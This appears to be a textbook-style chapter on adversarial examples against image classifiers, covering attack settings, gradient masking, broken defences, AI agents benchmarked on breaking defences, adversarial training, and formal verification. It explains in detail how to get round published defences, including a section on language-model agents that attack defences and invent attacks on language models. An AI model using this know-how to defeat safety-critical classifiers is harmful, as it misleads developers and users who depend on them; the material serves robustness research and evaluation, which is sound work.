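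When the attacker can't query the product, testers can use a transfer attack, in which they build adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the product. Larger perturbations may be worth trying too, because they transferred much better in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of stability, since Nakkiran built examples that fooled one network but hardly affected others trained on the same data.

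### Four attacks in one

Results from hand-tuned attacks are difficult to compare, and a developer who tunes an attack badly gets a flattering score. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a collection of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that reduces its own step size when progress stalls. It uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a loss based on ratios between raw scores, so multiplying every score by a constant has no effect.
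- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary.
- **Square Attack** changes square blocks of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses queries and no gradient.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein rechecked more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

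AutoAttack is a sensible baseline for comparing networks when testers have the weights and the perturbation budget is measured in a standard norm. But it is a fixed set of four attacks, and a system may have a weakness that none of them exploits. Talluri cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### How the settings change a PGD result

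*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) examined how far testers can rely on PGD. Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST and attacked them with 20 PGD steps from each of three random starting points. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
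| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

A tester who used only the smaller budget would have found the two adversarially trained networks almost equally robust. At twice the budget, one of them failed on more than 90% of the images. Testers should therefore try several budgets, especially if they aren't sure what an attacker can do.

Durgule also recorded the loss at every step and found similar, smooth curves for the two adversarially trained networks, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that smooth curves don't show how robust a network is. However, the recordings used a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks were about equally robust. The experiment is better evidence that measurements at one budget can't predict results at another. It also covers only one small network design and one image collection.

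A poorly chosen step size can make PGD weaker than FGSM, even though PGD takes more steps. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this in tests of security classifiers. The budgets went up to at least 0.30, but PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it couldn't change any value by more than 0.1. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD was stronger than FGSM. The paper attributes the problem to the way it scaled its tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images. In the three-input example, ten steps of 0.002 lower the score only to 0.084, and the answer stays the same.

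The paper recommends setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. A search that starts from the original input can then reach the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction, so a larger step is safer. Durgule used a step size of a quarter of the budget, with 20 steps.

Extra starting points may matter less than the step size. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) used two step sizes, a quarter and a tenth of the budget, and kept the most damaging result. It ranked 20 networks by a measure taken from the attack, and the order was nearly the same with one starting point as with five (rank correlation above 0.97). But the order can stay the same even if every network's robust accuracy falls, so testing a product against a fixed limit still requires several starting points. A simple way to choose the number of steps,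 described in *Strength in Numbers*, is to keep doubling it until accuracy stops falling.

### Gradient masking

Good settings don't help an attack if the gradient gives no useful direction for changing the input. Researchers call this gradient masking. It makes a network look stable even though adversarial examples are as close to the original inputs as ever.

Suppose the developer of the three-input classifier multiplies the score by 1,000 and passes it through a sigmoid, which turns it into a probability for class A:

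p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000s)).

The answers stay the same for every input, because multiplying a score by 1,000 doesn't change its sign. The classifier is therefore exactly as stable as before. For the original input, though, the sigmoid now receives 130, and p differs from 1 by only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵⁷. The usual loss is −log p, and its rate of change with each input is

−1000 × wᵢ × (1 − p).

For the first input, this is about −1.7 × 10⁻⁵⁴. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged, as does PGD started from the same point, and the tester records the defence as successful. But changing the input to (0.2, 0.2, 0) still fools the classifier, because the sigmoid then receives −100 and the classifier answers B with almost complete confidence.

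The remedy is to attack the raw score s, whose gradient is still (0.5, −1, 0.8).

The same fault occurs in networks without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. When they attacked one, a ResNet-20, on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, the first gradient was zero for all 1,000. The network was so confident that its probabilities had rounded to exactly 1 and 0. A simple linear classifier didn't have this problem.

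Mahmood and colleagues restored the attack with a version of AutoAttack's ratio loss that works for two classes. They used common network designs rather than ones known to be used in voting machines. In their hypothetical close election, an attack that succeeded on 10% of ballot bubbles could shift the margin by about 2.5 percentage points, so a misleading test could have serious consequences.

Gradients can also become useless for reasons unrelated to confidence. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes "shattered" gradients, which are missing or incorrect, and "stochastic" ones, which depend on randomness in the network.

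Rounding the input is a common cause of shattered gradients. If a defence rounds every pixel value to one decimal place, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Testers get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding when computing the network's output but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If a defence adds randomness, testers can average the gradient over many runs.

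Masking can also mislead methods that don't search for adversarial examples. CLEVER, for example, uses gradients sampled around an input to estimate how large a perturbation the network can withstand. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that these estimates can be far too high when a network contains a staircase function. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER avoids masking caused by softmax because it uses the network's raw scores, and that BPDA can handle the rounding in a staircase function. Testers still have to notice the masking before they can correct for it.

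### Signs that a test has failed

Some results are almost impossible if an attack is working properly, so they point to a faulty test.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | Enough small steps can reach any point that one large step can reach |
| Random noise, queries or transfer work better than a white-box attack | Someone who has the gradient can ignore it and use these methods too |
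| Accuracy rises as the budget grows | A larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation |
| Accuracy is higher under attack than without it | The attacker could have left the input alone |
| Accuracy stays above random guessing at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | The attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey |
| A stronger attack causes a sudden collapse in accuracy | The weaker attack had probably stalled |
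| The gradient is exactly zero for many inputs | The attack has no direction to follow |

For example, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 per input could lower the three-input classifier's score to −1.02. If FGSM still found nothing after the multiplication by 1,000, the tester would know the attack was at fault.

A clean result on every row doesn't prove that a network is stable, because the checks compare attacks with one another, and all of the attacks may have missed the same weakness. Researchers therefore expect developers to try an adaptive attack, which is designed specifically to defeat the defence under test.

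### A decade of broken defences

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, worked much like multiplying a network's raw scores by 1,000. Developers divided the raw scores by a large constant before softmax during training, so the network learned to produce very large scores. They removed the division after training, and the large scores made softmax's gradients almost vanish. Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence in 2017 by using gradients of the raw scores instead.

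In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) examined another defence, which made networks produce extreme internal values. They concluded that its apparent robustness was probably a side effect of limited numerical precision. In ReLU networks, scaling down the last layer's values was enough to make the attack work again.

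*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same pattern over the next few years. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, and the team got past all seven.

Those results made the problem widely known, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke another thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The developers of one had reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, and took the falling accuracy curve as crucial evidence that they weren't masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because accuracy at that budget should have fallen at least to the level of random guessing. They suspected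 a numerical fault, since the software applied a logarithm, then softmax, then another logarithm.

SABRE, a defence that filters noise out of inputs before a network classifies them, shows how long such mistakes can survive. IEEE S&P, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted it in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out several warning signs in the published results:

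- The reported accuracy was 92.66% at a budget of 0.5.
- On speech commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under a 20-step PGD attack.
- A 100-step PGD attack did less damage than FGSM.

Carlini then broke the software, and broke it again each time SABRE's developers released a new version.

| Version | Why the attack had failed | Carlini's change | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
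|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The test replaced a usable gradient with a poor approximation | Removed the approximation | 0% |
| Second | A faulty rounding function made the gradient point the wrong way | Used BPDA for the rounding | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to a few levels made the gradient zero | Skipped the rounding during the search, then restored it for the final test | 0% |
| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100%, for unknown reasons | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

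For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself, because the developers hadn't provided one. They released their own network with the third version, and the attack worked on it too.

The developers replied that SABRE filters noisier inputs more strongly, which could explain why accuracy rose under attack. They also accepted that harmful perturbations must exist at a budget of 0.5, but said that an attack might not find them. In saying so, they conceded that their accuracy figure showed how well the attack worked rather than how robust SABRE was. They had excluded attacks designed for SABRE from the scope of their work. This might be reasonable for a research experiment, but someone attacking a product can study its defence first and design an attack against it.

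Newer defences have had similar problems. Talluri describes research on diffusion-based purification, which uses an image-generating network to clean each input. Earlier tests of this defence had computed gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outcomes, and its robustness collapsed once researchers corrected both errors. Another study found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

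Given this record, a developer's own robustness figure deserves little trust until someone with a reason to break the defence has tried. Some defences do hold up, however. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training has survived adaptive attacks, although it lowers accuracy on clean inputs and protects poorly against kinds of attack that weren't used in training.

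### AI agents that break defences

Designing an attack for each defence used to take an expert, but AI can now do part of this work. Carlini gave GPT-4 a published checklist and screenshots of the SABRE paper's results and asked what looked wrong. GPT-4 correctly identified the impossible accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can carry out complete attacks. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image, and must alter the images to fool the defended network. It succeeds if it cuts the network's accuracy to less than half the original level. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

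| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest group of agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same work, broke the task into four stages. They counted how many of the 51 research defences Claude Sonnet 3.7 got through at each one:

1. It got the defended network to run on an image in a standard format for 31 defences.
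2. It obtained a gradient for 22.
3. It made FGSM work for 13.
4. It made a many-step attack work for 11.

Most failures therefore happened before the agent had a gradient to follow, many of them because of outdated software. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When the agent got a gradient that pointed in a useless direction, it never found the right correction, a step human experts had mastered in the earlier breaks.

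Some of the defences already had published attacks, which an agent might have memorised. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memorisation affected the results much, since even giving the agents the relevant attack paper didn't significantly raise their success rate. They also warn that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove a defence ineffective, because they may not have set up every defence in its best form.

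These models are all old now, so the percentages probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had invented algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones at attacking language models. It argues that every evaluation of a defence should include this kind of automated research.

In early 2025, an attempt to break one defence in the benchmark cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees, so a developer can afford many attempts before release. An attacker who obtains the code can afford them too. If the agents fail, the developer should find out where they got stuck, because an agent that couldn't run the software hasn't tested the defence.

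## Training for stability and proving it

Most published defences failed once someone attacked them properly, but adversarial training and certification have lasted. Adversarial training makes a network more stable, but testers can only measure how stable it is by attacking it, so the robust accuracy they report may be too high. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the network's answer for a given input. It covers attacks nobody has invented yet, but the proof can take too long to compute, and networks that are easy to prove stable tend to be less accurate.

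### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the average loss L on the training images as low as possible. Adversarial training lets an attacker alter each image first:

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ within the budget of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a perturbation and f is the network with weights θ. Researchers call this a min-max problem, because the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the developer is trying to lower. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual settings for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels per value. Each round of training has four steps:

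1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Attack the network with ten steps of PGD, each of which changes a value by up to two brightness levels.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

Because the weights change after every round, the developer has to compute new adversarial examples each time. A round therefore takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

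The three-input classifier from the previous section, with score 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.8x₃, shows the effect on a small scale. It gives the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) a score of 0.13, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower this by 0.1 × (0.5 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.23. The table compares one step of each kind of training on this input, using the standard two-class loss and a step size of 1.

| | Weights | Score without attack | Total size of weights | Lowest score under attack |
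|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.5, −1, 0.8) | 0.130 | 2.30 | −0.100 |
| After an ordinary step | (0.640, −0.953, 0.847) | 0.181 | 2.44 | −0.063 |
| After an adversarial step | (0.605, −0.895, 0.800) | 0.172 | 2.30 | −0.058 |

The ordinary step raises the score without an attack more than the adversarial step does, but it also increases the total size of the weights, which lets an attacker do more damage. The adversarial step leaves that total unchanged and ends with a slightly better worst-case score.

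For a deep network, PGD only approximates the attacker's best perturbation, so adversarial training guarantees nothing about perturbations that the attack missed.

TRADES, a widely used variant from 2019, splits the loss into two terms:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β × the maximum over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The term L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. The TRADES attacker therefore looks for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, regardless of the correct label. The developer chooses β, which sets how much stability counts relative to clean accuracy.

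In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues tried several values of β on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3, then fell slightly to 70.69%. Earlier researchers found β = 5 best for WideResNet, a convolutional design, so developers have to tune β for each type of network.

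Training for longer can also make a network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the developer first reduces the size of the training steps, then falls significantly as training continues. A common remedy is to set aside some training images, attack them after each pass through the data and keep the version of the network that does best on them. Another is to train on more images.

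### More images and more computing

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers now use image generators to make millions more. Wu and colleagues took synthetic images from a pool of 50 million and varied their share of the training data. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
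|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Synthetic images raised clean and robust accuracy by about 17 percentage points each. The network trained only on synthetic images did almost as well as the best mixture, although the generator had learned from CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a larger transformer and ten times as many passes through the data.

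Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. One of them has this form:

loss ≈ A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces A/Nᵃ and more images reduce B/Dᵇ, but neither changes E. Making the synthetic images more realistic lowers E somewhat.

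The formulas indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computing its developers used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it was about one percentage point more robust. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

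They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ calculations, so the prediction extends the formula far beyond the data used to fit it. A better training method could also change the formula's constants. Still, the estimate suggests that simply scaling up the 2024 method would be impractical.

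Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network to find out why accuracy might level off. Three members of the team tried to classify them. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three people from the same laboratory are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people, so the close match with the predicted limit may be partly a coincidence. But the invalid images are a problem for testers, because in pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, changing pixels by up to eight brightness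 levels can sometimes change what the picture shows.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Studies of adversarial training usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack. Each of the leaderboard's four tracks has its own images and budget. For each network, Bunzel looked up the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design or, failing that, a closely related one. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

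| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and robustness reduces accuracy far more there. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because only ten of the 38 CIFAR-100 networks had an exact match. Bunzel also took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of retraining the networks, so differences in training methods may account for part of each gap.

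The averages include some old and weak networks. The leading network on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, by Amini and colleagues, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, but Amini and colleagues used a technique that increases robustness after training. The most accurate ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. The robust network therefore makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images (6.4 per 100 instead of 0.5), and it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test set when attacked within the budget.

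The most robust networks on the other tracks are also far from reliable. On ImageNet, the top network has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 the figures are 75.13% and 44.78%. The newest networks in the comparison date from 2024, so better ones may exist.

Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable, depending on the data, but Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found evidence that current training methods lose more than necessary. They identified training images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of a tenth of the usual maximum size was enough to change the network's answer. Using smaller perturbations on these images during training improved clean accuracy and had almost no effect on robustness. Doing the same with the remaining images made the network much less robust. Wang and colleagues argue that training with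 full-strength attacks on the images near the boundary mainly makes the boundary more complicated. Their experiment used a small network and CIFAR-10, so the gain in accuracy may differ for larger networks and larger images.

### Changes that the training did not cover

Adversarial training lowers the loss only for perturbations within its budget. Training a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers changes of up to eight brightness levels in every value. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single value by 127 levels, which is outside that training. Likewise, training with the ℓ2 budget doesn't cover a change of eight levels in all 3,072 values, which has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the budget. Stability under one norm therefore doesn't imply stability under the other at these budgets.

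The same problem can occur with a larger budget in the same norm, as it did for one of Durgule's networks. It also occurs with changes that don't fit a norm budget, such as heavy rain on traffic signs. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested networks against six kinds of change, including masks, weather effects and changes of artistic style. Further training on adversarial examples helped ResNet50 networks cope with changes to an image's structure, but not with changes to its colours.

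Larger models were more stable across these tests. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the attacks' success rate by about 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in training data. Developers can also train on several kinds of change, or retrain when a new one appears. Talluri describes a method by Dai and colleagues that continues robust training as attacks evolve. Developers still have to know about a new kind of change before they can train on it.

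Robust networks can also divide images into categories differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four leading robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed, with one preferring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They showed each picture to ten people, who chose between the same two labels. The classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority choice of the other people who saw the picture matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

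The classifiers' figures look worse than they are because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them matched each person's choice, so their average had to be 50%. None of the four did clearly better than the others, which is the informative result. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

Stronger evidence comes from 17 robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. Hoak, Li and McDaniel also found, across 144 models, only a weak overall correlation between robustness and similarity to human vision.

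Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training affects the network's answers only near natural images. It doesn't directly teach the network where to place the boundary between two classes farther from those images, and their generated pictures could be near natural images or far from them. A developer who wants a network to treat unusual objects as people therefore has to test for that separately.

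### Proving stability with intervals

For a linear classifier, a certificate takes one line of arithmetic. The three-input classifier has a score of 0.13, and the absolute values of its weights sum to 2.3. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can lower the score by at most 0.05 × 2.3 = 0.115, so the score stays at or above 0.015 and the answer stays A. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can lower the score to −0.10, so the classifier is provably unstable at that budget. The largest budget it can withstand is 0.13/2.3, or about 0.057.

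Interval bounds extend this calculation to networks with several layers. The method gives every input value a lowest and a highest possible value, then computes the lowest and highest possible value of everything the network calculates from them:

1. Describe each input as a centre c and a radius r. At the start, r is the budget.
2. For a weighted sum, compute the centre from the input centres as usual. To get the radius, multiply each input's radius by the size of its weight and add the results.
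3. For a ReLU, apply the function to both ends of the interval.
4. Repeat for each layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class, minus the highest possible score for any other class, is positive, the answer can't change.

This takes only about as much work as running the network twice, but the intervals can be much too wide. Suppose a developer rewrites the three-input classifier as a network with two hidden values:

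a = ReLU(x₁ + 0.8x₃) and b = ReLU(0.5x₁ + x₂), with the score a − b.

For positive inputs, this gives the same score as before. With a budget of 0.05, a lies between 0.29 and 0.47, and b lies between 0.175 and 0.325. The true minimum score is still 0.015, but the interval method subtracts the largest b from the smallest a and gets 0.29 − 0.325 = −0.035, so it can't prove the network stable. No input can produce that score, because x₁ would have to be 0.25 in the calculation of a and 0.35 in the calculation of b. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so interval bounds prove little about a deep network with ordinary training.

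Developers can get around this with certified training, in which they compute the loss from the worst scores that the intervals allow. This pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. It also restricts the network more than stability requires, and usually lowers clean accuracy more than adversarial training does.

### Exact verification

Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that a property holds or finds an input that violates it. This works because a ReLU has only two modes, passing its input on or outputting zero. Once the mode of every ReLU is known, the network is linear and its lowest score is easy to find.

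In the example, both ReLUs receive only positive inputs, so a − b simplifies to 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.8x₃ and the verifier finds the true minimum of 0.015. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, the verifier may have to check both cases. With 50 such ReLUs there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or more than a thousand trillion. Modern verifiers avoid checking most of them by using a method called branch and bound. They track how each value depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds than plain intervals. They split the problem into cases only if these bounds are inconclusive, and drop each case as soon as a bound proves it safe.

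The best-known test of such tools is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the situation of the aircraft and chooses one of five turn advisories. In 2017, researchers wrote ten safety properties for the networks. One requires the score for "no conflict" to stay within a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Each property covers a whole range of situations, not just small changes to a single input. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems.

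The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now solved all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. For each failure, the tool produces a specific situation in which the network violates the property, which a developer can use to correct the network. A proof covers only the network and doesn't show that the aircraft's sensors supply the right five numbers.

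### Which networks current tools can verify

The July 2026 competition also included larger networks. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that finished first overall. "Undecided" means the tool found neither a proof nor a violation within the time limit.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
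| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Convolutional network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone doesn't reliably predict whether a proof is possible. The tool handled the largest network, VGG16, without difficulty, but left more than a third of the problems undecided for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. The number of ReLUs that could be in either mode matters more, and it grows with the budget. The VGG16 problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, but Ladner and colleagues don't state how large the changes were, so the result doesn't show that anyone can prove such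 a network stable at a useful budget. The transformer problems used a budget of only one brightness level, and their designers had left out the images that were easy to verify.

The traffic-sign results are discouraging. The most accurate of the three classifiers identifies 96.45% of German signs correctly. The test problems used three images per classifier, with maximum changes ranging from 1 to 15 brightness levels. No tool proved stability in any case, and α,β-CROWN found a violation in 80% of them. These classifiers restrict their weights to +1 and −1 to save computing power, so the results may not apply to other sign classifiers.

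A separate set of tests used networks with certified training. The measure here is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the answer is stable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
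| Wider, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8/255, the leading adversarially trained network has 93.6% clean accuracy and withstands AutoAttack on 75.28% of images. Requiring a proof thus lowers clean accuracy by about 36 percentage points. At 2/255, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, perhaps only because the verifier ran out of time more often.

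Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition organisers included problems with hidden violations that standard attacks have trouble finding. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on these, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 wrong answers across the main competition. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. That could be real progress, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The transformer problems also exclude images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would be hard to detect.

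Rounding can also make a proof unreliable, because the proof may assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds every result. When an answer is very close to the decision boundary, the computer's answer may differ from the proved one. Developers who rely on a proof should therefore check it with a second tool and also test the network with an adversarial attack.

Building a verifier now takes much less work than it used to. Webbe and Bak built one, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It finished a close second in a competition, and the organisers found no wrong answers in its results.

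### Proof by adding noise

Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size because it only requires running the network, not analysing its layers. The developer adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The certificate applies to this procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the network alone.

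Suppose the network answers "panda" for a noisy copy with probability p, where p is more than 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The argument has five steps:

1. The images that the network calls "panda" form a region, and a noisy copy of the original image x lands in it with probability p.
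2. An attacker moves the centre of the noise from x to a point at distance r. The probability of landing in the region changes, by an amount that depends on its shape.
3. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst possible shape is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Any other region with probability p at x keeps at least as much probability after the move.
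4. For this worst shape, the boundary lies at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After a move of r towards it, the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
5. This stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so "panda" remains the most common answer.

A linear classifier has exactly this worst shape. For the three-input classifier, the formula gives a radius of 0.095 for every σ. This radius is the true ℓ2 distance to the classifier's boundary.

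For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, changes each value by 1.16/√150,528 = 0.0030, or about 0.76 of a brightness level. The certificate therefore doesn't cover changing every value by one level, which is about the size of the panda perturbation. It does cover changing any single value from black to white, which has an ℓ2 norm of 1.

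A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of half the full brightness range, so developers have to train the network on noisy images, and the network loses fine detail it could otherwise use. As the noise increases, p tends to fall, and the radius eventually shrinks.

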